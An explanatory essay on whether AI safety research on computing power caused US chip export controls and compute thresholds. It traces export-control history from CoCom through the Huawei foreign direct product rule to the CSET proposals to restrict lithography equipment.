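# Did AI safety research on computing power cause US chip controls and compute thresholds?

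## The policies, the people and what would count as causing them

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, comes from specialised chips. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers who feared a catastrophe from advanced AI argued that governments could steer the technology by controlling those chips. The US government then took several steps of this kind. In October 2022 it cut off sales of the best AI chips to China. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and the Commerce Department later proposed that cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. Several people who had argued for chip controls held White House jobs while officials wrote the first of these rules.

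Critics and admirers alike think the researchers had a great deal of influence. In Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Jacob Davis called longtermists "key players" in the chip decision. Longtermists hold that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, and many of them rank AI among the worst threats to it. Davis later wrote, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, that the controls looked "carefully directed" by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Criticism also comes from the right. In a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter, the Republican senator Ted Cruz told the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much government work, that it "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting the 2023 order.

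Among admirers, Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, listed Biden's AI safety measures as an achievement of effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplies much of the money and staff for AI risk work, though he added "probably, I have no secret knowledge". ChinaTalk, in *CSET*, named the centre its think tank of the year and wrote that the centre's research had "transformed policy debates" on subjects including chip export controls. In the forum thread *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, even a commenter who rejected most of Davis's article accepted that CSET was a major contributor to the 2022 controls.

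Other accounts leave these people out. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with Cold War export controls, starts with China's growing military threat, moves to the first Trump administration's restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei, and treats Biden's rules as a dramatic expansion of the same effort. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, doubts even the military motive. He told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that the controls are really about economic competition.

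### Chips and the companies behind them

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, much of which can run at the same time. An ordinary processor handles varied tasks quickly but only a few at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for video games, does thousands of small calculations at once. Developers therefore train models on GPUs or on chips designed only for AI.

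*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the compute used to train a model to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance is then the car's speed. Compute is measured in operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's A100, would need 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^11 seconds to reach it, which is more than 10,000 years. Ten thousand such chips, running together nonstop, would need a little over a year. Developers therefore buy chips by the thousand, and the speed of the connections between chips matters nearly as much as the chips themselves.

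More training compute reliably lowers a model's error rate, though its practical abilities improve less smoothly. According to the same article, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. That is why people who want to govern AI are interested in compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call it a key driver of progress and a promising policy tool, but warn that using it this way could create new risks for society.

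Very few companies are involved in producing these chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them but owns no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print circuits onto silicon with light, and on other machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published in October 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, by one brokerage's estimate, and that no advanced chip factory anywhere could operate without US technology. A stage of the supply chain that so few firms hold is called a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can deny it to others.

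### How the United States blocks a sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Its basic tool is the licence requirement. BIS publishes a technical description of a product and a list of destinations, and a company must apply for a licence before shipping a matching product to any of them. BIS can announce in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it will almost always refuse them. The 2022 chip rule worked this way, so CSIS described it as a licence requirement in law but a ban in practice.

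The Entity List restricts exports to particular customers. Once BIS adds a foreign organisation to it, sellers need a licence to supply that organisation with US goods, including goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that the list exists to deny American technology to companies that cannot be trusted with it, not to put them out of business. CSIS interpreted the 2022 measures against about 28 listed Chinese chip design and supercomputing organisations as an attempt to put them out of business.

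Both instruments had a gap, which the Trump administration discovered after it put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Suppliers kept selling to Huawei. As Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China, they argued that goods never shipped from the US were not US exports. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by extending US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. TSMC's factories use American machines, so from 2020 Washington could forbid TSMC to sell Huawei chips that had never been in the United States. A chipmaker that breaks the rule risks losing access to those machines. Few other governments could impose such controls. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* found that US allies often lack an equivalent of either this rule or the Entity List.

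### Three families of policy

Controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment are the oldest of the policies in dispute, and they determine who may own the hardware.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model's developer, American or foreign, has legal duties such as reporting or safety testing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls Biden's 2023 order "the first living example". The European Union adopted a threshold in 2024.

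Cloud rules deal with renting chips. A Chinese company can use restricted chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia without importing any. Estevez considers this remote access riskier than smuggling, which he thinks brings in too few chips to matter much. One remedy is to make cloud providers verify their customers' identities.

Policy writers often treat the three policies as a package. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes adding thresholds and cloud checks to export controls, because an adversary would find several layers harder to evade than one. But it is better to consider the researchers' influence on each policy separately. Rivalry with China is an obvious explanation for a ban on selling chips to China, but a much less obvious one for a rule that makes American companies report to their own government. The case that researchers influenced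 the thresholds therefore starts out stronger than the case that they influenced the chip controls.

### Who counts as an AI risk researcher

People arguing about influence tend to treat three groups as one. AI risk researchers say they work on AI policy because they fear a catastrophe from advanced AI. Security scholars at institutions such as CSET study military and technological competition, sometimes with money from donors who share that fear. Trade and defence officials have neither that motive nor that funding. Estevez, a career defence official, belongs to this third group. He compares access to the best chips to having better radar, and speaks of "continuity of action" between Trump's first term and Biden's.

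The groups are hardest to separate at CSET. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI risk research, launched it with a grant of $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains the CSET grants as a way to get governments better advice on matters likely to affect "transformative AI", such as technology competition between great powers. But the staff had varied backgrounds. Open Philanthropy's account of the founding team includes Helen Toner, one of its own former analysts, and William Hannas, a former senior China analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency. Jason Matheny, the first director, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and had also worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk.

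The Wire China names five people from these circles who had joined the Biden administration by 2021 and worked on technology policy there: Matheny, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Chris McGuire. How many of them count as part of the AI risk network depends on the definition. If membership requires a public record of work on existential risk, only Matheny clearly qualifies. If a post at CSET is enough, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan also qualify. McGuire had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created, and qualifies only if any outside expert does. The definition matters most for Chhabra, a security scholar whom several former officials described as a key architect of the chip controls. Whether the AI risk network did the central work on the controls therefore depends on whether his post at CSET makes him part of it.

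Stated motives do not always settle the question either. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Buchanan said his whole career had aimed at American leadership over China in AI and at technology that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", which combines the competition and safety motives. The same problem came up in the forum thread on Davis's article, over Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired NSCAI. Schmidt has warned of existential risk from AI. One commenter replied that Schmidt seems to regard AI much as people once regarded the atomic bomb, as something dangerous that the United States should build first.

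### Four things research might change

The phrases "key players", "outsized role" and "transformed policy debates" are vague about what would have been different without the research. So is the claim in CSET's *2023 Annual Report* that its early work "laid part of the groundwork" for the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. These claims could mean any of four things.

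The largest claim is that research determined whether a policy happened at all. A smaller claim is that it changed when the policy happened. Timing mattered in 2022 because officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip, so a rule issued a year later would have been weaker. But research was not the only influence on timing. A former official told The Wire China that China's military exercises around Taiwan that August made the work more urgent.

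Research can also change a policy's form, and technical experts have an obvious advantage there. In 2023 the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as the A800, which Nvidia had adapted to comply with the first rule. The other departments and the White House refused. Someone who wins such an argument changes which chips China can buy, even if the controls were never in doubt.

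Finally, causing a policy matters less if the policy doesn't last. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on taking office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In August 2025 he also lifted a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

These come apart in practice. In a 2026 forum debate about the AI safety movement as a whole, *The AI people have been right a lot*, a defender of the movement conceded that some of its successes would have come anyway, and answered that "happening earlier is still better". That gives up the claim about whether and keeps the one about when. (Anyone who thinks the chip controls were a mistake will of course count an earlier start as a cost.)

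### Two tests for a causal claim

Nobody can rerun 2022 without CSET to see whether the US would still have adopted the chip controls. Political scientists who study what caused a single decision instead ask how surprising each piece of evidence would be if the causal claim were false. Two kinds of evidence are especially useful, and they work in opposite ways.

A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to remain plausible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator gives a claim even odds of being true, and that the evidence would turn up 95 percent of the time if the claim is true and 70 percent if it is false. Finding the evidence raises the claim's probability only to about 58 percent, while failing to find it lowers the probability to about 14 percent.

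For the chip controls, one such hoop test is that the proposals must have come before the decision and the people who made the decision must have known them. This claim passes easily, because Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan had co-written CSET reports urging controls on chips and chipmaking equipment before they joined the administration. But the rival explanation passes too. By the end of 2020 the Trump administration had used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, put China's leading chipmaker on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to hold back ASML's best machines. The Wire China also reports that Biden's team had instructions to start on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, which suggests that someone more senior already wanted them.

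A smoking-gun test is the reverse. It looks for evidence that is unlikely to exist even if the claim is true, but far less likely to exist if the claim is false. If the chance of finding the evidence is 20 percent when the claim is true and 1 percent when it is false, finding it raises a 50 percent probability that the claim is true to about 95 percent, while a failed search lowers it only to about 45 percent.

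A dated draft from an outside researcher, with wording that later appears in the law, would be evidence of this kind. The closest example involves the 2023 order. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee letter cites reporting by Politico that RAND staff, by then under Matheny, gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that contains the reporting duty. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter reproduces no draft, but it cites a match between the order and six recommendations that a RAND official made to Congress on 19 September 2023. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Biden signed the order only six weeks later and the official may have been recommending what was already in it. A RAND draft from that spring with the same compute threshold would nearly prove that RAND shaped the form of the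 duty, but it would not show whether the White House would have written one without RAND.

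## US restrictions on Chinese chips before 2021

CSET opened in early 2019. Its scholars urged chip controls in reports published in 2020, and the first of its alumni entered the White House in January 2021. The centre therefore cannot have influenced US actions against Chinese chip buyers before 2019. Its researchers could in principle have influenced US actions in 2019 and 2020, so for those years it matters when each campaign began and what reasons officials gave.

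### Keeping China two generations behind

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales through a committee called CoCom. Its members agreed not to sell listed items to the Soviet bloc or China, and had to approve other sensitive sales unanimously. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in 1996 and had 33 member countries by 2002. Its members agree on a list of sensitive goods and tell one another about some of their sales, but they cannot veto each other's sales.

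Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, examined the results of the Wassenaar Arrangement at the request of the Republican senator Fred Thompson. *Export Controls* (2002) concluded that the arrangement had not hindered China's purchases of chipmaking equipment, because the United States was the only member that considered the purchases a problem.

American officials had their own informal practice of keeping China at least two generations behind the best chip factories. Each new generation shrinks the features on a chip by about 28 percent. The most advanced chips in 2002 had features of 0.13 microns, so chips two generations older had features of about 0.25 microns (0.13 ÷ 0.72²) and fit roughly a quarter as many components in the same area.

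The departments of Commerce, Defense and State told GAO's auditors that this practice was not the goal of their policy. But the under secretary who ran export controls had described it to GAO in 2001, and Commerce described it again in its comments on the draft report. Under the written regulations, officials were to approve sales to China unless the goods would directly and significantly help specific areas of its military, and they approved most of them. Since 1987, the government had not completed a study of whether China could buy the same machines elsewhere. GAO estimated that China's best factories were by then only one generation behind.

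Chhabra, who helped design Biden's controls, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the two-generation idea caught on only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no major rival planning to fight it. Policy in those years was often permissive. By 2008 Commerce had a programme that let Chinese factories it trusted buy American chipmaking equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) warned that the department might not be able to ensure that the factories used the equipment as intended.

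Computers had a numerical limit. GAO's *Export Controls*, on high-performance machines, described a threshold in millions of operations a second, above which a computer needed a licence for China, India or Russia. Presidents adjusted the number as ordinary computers improved. Officials were thus writing computing performance into export law well before anyone proposed doing so because of AI risk. (This was a limit on a machine's speed, not on training compute.)

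### Supercomputers and nuclear weapons

In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi processors to Chinese supercomputing projects, as CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* reported. Intel had been selling these chips to China for years. It applied for the licence, but Commerce refused, according to Space Daily's *No Deal Intel Can't Sell Chips to China Over US Nuclear Fears*.

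The chips were for Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer in the world. Its owners planned to raise its capacity from 33 petaflops to more than 110 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades* noted that the upgrade depended on the new Xeons.

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) broadened its earlier refusal by adding four institutions to the Entity List: China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres. According to its notice, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), BIS did so because the university had used American processors to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which officials believed were in use for "nuclear explosive activities". BIS said it would consider licence applications for the four institutions case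 by case, a milder policy than the presumption of denial it applied to seven other names in the same notice.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury makes these listings. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, whatever the original reason for the listing.

The 2015 listing also affected Nvidia, because Tianhe-1A used its GPUs, as eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* pointed out. So more than seven years before the October 2022 controls, concern about nuclear weapons had already led the US government to stop Nvidia's GPUs from reaching particular Chinese buyers. The listing did not slow Chinese supercomputing for long. In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world rankings with processors designed in China.

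In 2019, BIS added the supercomputer maker Sugon, three related firms and a computing institute in Wuxi to the Entity List. According to Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*, BIS said Sugon, the institute and the defence university were leading China's effort to build exascale computers, which are a thousand times faster than petascale ones. BIS's concerns again included nuclear weapons and encryption.

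### The science advisers' report

While BIS was dealing with individual laboratories, Obama's science advisers were considering the whole chip industry. In 2014 China had announced a plan to reach world-class capability in every major part of the chip business by 2030, with about $150 billion in public and state-influenced money over ten years. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) responded in January 2017 with *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors*.

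Most of the working group's members came from business. John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Paul Otellini, a former chief executive of Intel, led the group, which included a former head of Applied Materials and the executive chairman of Qualcomm. Eric Schmidt sat on the council that adopted the report. The working group feared that subsidised Chinese companies would drive better companies out of the market and leave the US military dependent on suppliers it could not trust.

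PCAST's main advice was to "win the race by running faster". It argued that slowing China down was probably impossible, and would be undesirable even if it were possible, because chips would stop improving American living standards and weapons if American firms stopped innovating. As a secondary measure, PCAST wanted the United States to strengthen export controls together with its allies, because controls by one country were losing their effect and made allies suspect a commercial motive. It also warned that using security powers for openly economic ends "could easily backfire". Obama's Commerce Department welcomed the report in *Supporting a Vibrant and Competitive American Semiconductor Industry* (2017) and described its recommendations as partly a response to Chinese protectionism.

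In early 2017, a group that advised the president and had strong reasons to worry about Chinese chips recommended against making it the main aim to hold China back. This suggests that the 2022 controls were not inevitable. Schmidt, who belonged to the group, later chaired NSCAI, which in 2021 recommended coordinated export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. People in his position changed their minds between those dates, partly because of what the Trump administration did next.

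### ZTE and the new export law

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had sold products with American parts to Iran and North Korea. It was already on the Entity List under Obama (Politico, 2018). In March 2017 the company agreed to pay $1.19 billion, which the U.S. Department of Commerce described as a record for an export case (*Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty*, 2017). ZTE also accepted a suspended denial order, which Commerce could activate during the next seven years if the company broke the terms.

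The Commerce Department activated a denial order against ZTE in April 2018. ZTE had told the government that it was disciplining the employees responsible, but had paid them full bonuses. A denial order is harsher than an Entity List entry because it bars the company from taking part in any transaction covered by US export rules. Wilbur Ross, Trump's Commerce Secretary, called ZTE's behaviour "egregious" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), and the department described the order as a regulatory action unrelated to trade disputes.

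That became harder to believe in May, when Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping were working on a way to get ZTE back into business. In June the company agreed to pay another $1.4 billion, replace its board and senior managers, and accept BIS-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. Commerce lifted the order in July (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018). "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Ross said in an interview quoted in Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

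The ZTE case began as sanctions enforcement and had nothing to do with AI. It mattered for later policy because it showed officials in Washington and Beijing how quickly losing American parts could stop a large Chinese company. Chhabra dates China's loss of faith in American suppliers to this case and the Huawei case that followed. He thinks this weakens the usual objection that chip controls push China to make its own chips, because China already had that motive before 2022.

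Congress thought Trump had let ZTE off lightly. Senators led by the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen tried to restore the ban through the annual defence bill. Congress dropped their provision from the final version but included the Export Control Reform Act. The Act's main sponsors in the House were Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, and Eliot Engel, its senior Democrat. Trump signed the defence bill on 13 August 2018.

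The Act gave BIS standing authority from Congress to control exports. The previous export law had expired in 2001, and since then presidents had kept the regulations in force with emergency powers that they had to renew every year. BIS cited the Act as its authority for the 2020 Huawei rule.

The Act also told the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that might need new controls. In November 2018, BIS published a notice asking the public which ones to consider, and listed AI chipsets as a candidate alongside biotechnology, robotics and other fields. This is the clearest sign that US export officials were thinking about AI chips before CSET existed. It is weak evidence that they would have controlled them, because BIS listed so many fields and the process had led to no controls on AI chips by January 2021. Outsiders expected AI to matter more. By January 2020,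 Abdelhady (2020) had told lawyers in *Federal AI Panel Report May Help Guide New Export Controls* that NSCAI's work might shape future rules.

### Fujian Jinhua and the Dutch machine

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company close to finishing a large memory chip factory. The American memory maker Micron accused Jinhua of stealing its designs. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List. The government also brought criminal charges against the company, but a judge later acquitted it.

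The official reason for restricting exports to Fujian Jinhua was both economic and military. In *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), the U.S. Department of Commerce argued that the company's new factory, probably using American technology, threatened the survival of US suppliers. According to Lawder's *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua* (2018), the concern was that cheap Chinese chips could bankrupt American companies that also supplied the armed forces. PCAST had described much the same danger, but the administration responded by restricting exports to the competitor. Jinhua needed American machines and engineers to run them, and the factory soon stalled.

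The dispute over ASML had started by then. In 2018 the Dutch government gave the company a licence to sell its most advanced machine, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, to a Chinese customer. Press accounts identified the customer as SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes what happened next, based on accounts from people involved.

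American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. At the time, they could require a US licence for many high-tech foreign goods bound for China if American parts made up more than 25 percent of the value. The Commerce Department audited the machine, which was priced at $150 million, and found that its American parts fell short of that threshold.

The United States could therefore only try to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed the Dutch government's permission to export one. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale when he visited the Netherlands in June 2019. The export licence expired unused at the end of that month. On 18 July, during Rutte's visit to the White House,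 deputy national security adviser Charles Kupperman raised the matter with Dutch officials, and Rutte received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government then decided not to renew the licence.

The ASML campaign is the most telling episode of the period for judging who caused the US chip controls. Like the later equipment controls, it aimed to persuade an ally to withhold a machine that China could not make. Diplomats, defence officials and White House staff started the campaign in 2018, before CSET opened. Reuters described the uses at issue as military equipment and consumer electronics, and did not mention AI.

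### Why the first Huawei listing failed

On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, and in August it added 46 more. Officials cited alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* reports that many experts thought officials also wanted to weaken Huawei because they feared that China could spy through the 5G networks the company was selling around the world.

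The Entity List restricts only goods that are "subject to" US export regulations. All goods of American origin are subject to them, but foreign-made goods were covered only in limited circumstances. Huawei's most important chips, which it designed itself and had TSMC make in Taiwan, were usually not covered.

One test was whether a product's American content exceeded 25 percent, the same limit that had kept officials from stopping ASML. A hypothetical phone chip that sells for $40 and contains $4 worth of controlled American material has an American share of 10 percent, so it passes freely. The American machines used to make the chip don't count toward this share, because they stay in the factory.

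The other test was the old foreign direct product rule. It covered foreign goods made directly from certain American technology, but only if the United States controlled that kind of good for national security reasons and the goods were going to particular countries. Ordinary phone chips were not controlled for those reasons, so the rule did not cover them, however much American technology had gone into them.

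American chip companies could use the same gap to supply Huawei from factories abroad. BIS had also issued a temporary licence that allowed some business with Huawei to continue. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* (2020) reported that BIS was still extending that licence a year later. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that there was a "massive gap" between the pain the administration had promised and what it inflicted.

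### How the 2020 rule repaired it

In May 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule for Huawei alone. Under the new text (Federal Register, 2020), whether the rule covered a chip depended on who the chip was for and which tools had made it, and the finished chip no longer had to be sensitive.

BIS attached a footnote to the Entity List entries for Huawei and its 114 foreign affiliates, and the new rule applied to companies with that footnote. If Huawei's engineers designed a chip with American design software, the design fell under US regulations. A chip that a foreign factory made to a Huawei design also fell under US regulations if a machine essential to its production was a direct product of American technology. The rule's list of relevant technologies included types that BIS had otherwise barely restricted.

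TSMC, for example, uses American machines to deposit thin layers of material on silicon, and cannot make Huawei's phone processors without them. Because TSMC knows the chips are for Huawei, it needs a US government licence before delivering them. BIS gave manufacturers 120 days to deliver chips that were already in production on 15 May.

The May rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed. In August, BIS extended it to chips designed by others, added more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List and ended the temporary licence (Justia, *Bureau of Industry and Security 2020*, 2020).

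Ross said the aim was to stop Huawei from obtaining advanced chips made with American technology. Kevin Wolf, who had worked on export controls in the Obama administration, told WIRED that the rule covered items that were not sensitive and "had nothing to do with any AI". He and his colleagues assumed the rule would be a one-off.

This rule became the legal model for the October 2022 controls. Rasser and Wolf (2022) point out in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that a rule covering everything made with American equipment covers every advanced GPU in the world. Biden's officials kept that coverage but applied the rule to a type of chip and a country instead of a named customer.

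The Trump administration seems to have influenced the researchers, not the other way around. McGuire told The Wire China that he and his colleagues at NSCAI saw a chokepoint in the supply chain and that Trump's officials had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off". In 2018, an outside analyst could have proposed a worldwide ban on selling AI chips to China, but it would have been far from obvious that BIS could enforce it.

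### SMIC and what was still for sale

In December 2020, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List because of its alleged ties to the Chinese military. By default, it would deny licences for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and it would judge other applications case by case. Most chipmaking machines can make more than one generation of chips, so few were "uniquely required" for the advanced ones. Rasser and Wolf note that the Trump administration granted SMIC and Huawei licences for some older technology in consumer products. In effect, BIS was applying to a single company the old practice of keeping China a few generations behind.

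WIRED judged that all these steps "didn't require visions of advanced AI to make sense in Washington", where military modernisation, human rights abuses and unfair trade were reasons enough. Documents from the time support this. Some officials may have had AI in mind without saying so, but a sanctions violation, a nuclear weapons programme, an accusation of theft or a fear of espionage is enough to explain most of the campaigns.

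The major steps were also narrow, each naming a company, a laboratory or one machine. Two weeks before the Huawei rule, BIS had published several broader rules tightening controls on exports to countries including China, which Davis Polk's *U.S. Government Tightens Export Control* (2020) summarised. BIS's *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020) abolished an exception that had let sellers ship some controlled goods to civilian buyers without a licence. But the best AI chips were not controlled goods, so in January 2021 a Chinese internet company that was not on the Entity List could order thousands of Nvidia A100s, the leading chips for training AI models.

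The United States also had no country-wide control on most advanced chipmaking equipment. *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, an October 2020 paper on this equipment, said that American companies had long exported it to China and that the danger to national security had long been debated. Apart from SMIC, Jinhua and other listed buyers, Chinese factories could still buy most of what Applied Materials and Lam Research made. Even after losing the EUV sale, ASML had expected its sales to China to rise in 2020 because it could keep shipping older machines.

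## The argument that chips are the most controllable input to AI

Most researchers who wrote about chips and AI before 2021 wanted the United States and its allies to stop China from buying the machines that make advanced chips, but to keep selling it the chips themselves for civilian use. Under that policy, Chinese internet companies could have gone on buying A100s. The October 2022 rule stopped sales of both the machines and the chips, so anyone who traces the rule to this research has to explain why it went further than most of the researchers proposed.

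### Algorithms, data and computing power

The argument starts from a description of what AI needs. Ben Buchanan gave a well-known version in August 2020 in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text, wrote an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable numbers, and ran it on powerful computers for days. Computer scientists had long divided their subject into computing power, algorithms and data, and Buchanan offered this division to policymakers as a way of thinking about national security.

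A government that wants to influence AI then has to ask which of the three inputs it can control. Hwang (2018) had already compared them in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Hwang expected governments to struggle to control research, software or specialists, because researchers publish their algorithms openly, companies give away their software tools, and more people learn to use them every year. Chips come from a few companies with large factories in fixed locations, so Hwang concluded that hardware was easier to monitor than software or data, and that its makers would find it harder to evade rules.

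CSET's first document on the subject is a letter from Matheny (2019) to the Commerce Department, answering BIS's notice on emerging technologies. He thought controls on AI software would fail because software is easy to copy and lawyers cannot define it precisely. He expected careful researchers to respond by sharing too little, while careless ones ignored the rules. He also worried that controls would limit American companies' access to talent, since immigrants made up more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers.

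A year later, Flynn (2020) expanded the letter into a CSET paper, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. He compared general-purpose AI software to a machine shop, which can make many specialised tools and which its owners want everyone to use. He thought controls made more sense for the specialised tools, such as a trained surveillance system, and for military data sets, but existing rules already covered these. In his view, most other data and software were not worth trying to control.

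That leaves computing power, which Hwang thought some research trends were making even more important. A program that learns by playing against itself, or by practising in a simulation, produces its own training examples, so its developers can replace scarce data with extra computing. But he warned that the opportunity to control AI through chips might not last. Researchers were also working on systems that learn from very few examples, and a country that feared losing its chip supply would have a reason to speed that work up. Hwang listed export rules, subsidies for domestic chipmaking and hardware standards as possible tools, without recommending any particular one.

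So far the argument shows only that computing power is easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Whether a government can withhold it depends on how few companies there are at the most concentrated stage of production, and on which governments regulate them.

### From the lithography machine to the AI chip

A chip factory builds circuits on a disc of silicon by repeating a few operations many times. It lays down a thin film of material, prints a pattern on it with light, and etches away what it doesn't need. The printing step is lithography, and it limits how small the transistors, the switches that do the calculating, can be. In 2020 the smallest ones in mass production belonged to the "5-nanometre" generation. (A fingernail grows that much in about five seconds.)

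Khan and Flynn (2020) examined this chain in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published that April. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon sold lithography machines that could mass-produce chips at 90 nanometres or below. Both made immersion machines, which can print chips from 45 down to 7 nanometres. Only ASML made the EUV machines that factories need to mass-produce 5-nanometre chips. According to Flynn's CSET paper, ASML built a few dozen a year, charged about $116 million for each, and could not keep up with orders.

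The next stage, chip manufacturing, had also become concentrated in a few companies. Khan and Flynn counted 94 chipmakers that could produce 180-nanometre chips, the leading generation in 1999. Only three, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, had or planned factories for 5-nanometre chips. Each such factory cost more than $10 billion, with as much as 80 percent spent on machines. Nvidia, at the end of the chain, sends its designs to TSMC and sells the finished chips.

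A Chinese company that wanted to make its own equivalent of an Nvidia GPU might copy or steal a design, which Matheny considered relatively easy. It would then need a factory with lithography machines from the Netherlands or Japan. If both governments refused to allow the exports, the company could not manufacture the chip.

Refusing only the EUV machines, as the Dutch had already done, would not have been enough. Nvidia's A100 is a 7-nanometre chip, and a skilled Chinese factory with immersion machines could in principle make something similar. Khan and Flynn therefore gave the highest priority to controlling all lithography equipment that could print at 45 nanometres or below. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already required licences for such machines (with a loophole for some of the better immersion models), but usually granted them. Khan and Flynn wanted the three countries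 to stop granting them. In time, this would have left Chinese factories with 65-nanometre machines, six generations behind the A100. If each generation doubles the number of transistors that fit in the same space, a Chinese company would have needed about 2⁶ = 64 chips to match the transistor count of one 7-nanometre chip the size of the A100, and far more electricity to run them.

The proposal was much harsher than anything the US government had adopted, and than the limits BIS placed on SMIC eight months later.

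Khan and Flynn estimated that their controls would reduce the share of the world's factory capacity held by China's chipmakers from 15.2 percent to 10.6 percent. Measured by transistors instead of silicon discs, the share would fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. These numbers are rough, because Khan and Flynn had to assume that every factory used all its capacity for the smallest transistors it could make. They also assumed, based on how quickly Fujian Jinhua's factory had stalled, that Chinese engineers could not keep the existing machines running without foreign help.

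The plan depended on allies because American companies made 47 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to Matheny's letter, but none of the advanced lithography machines.

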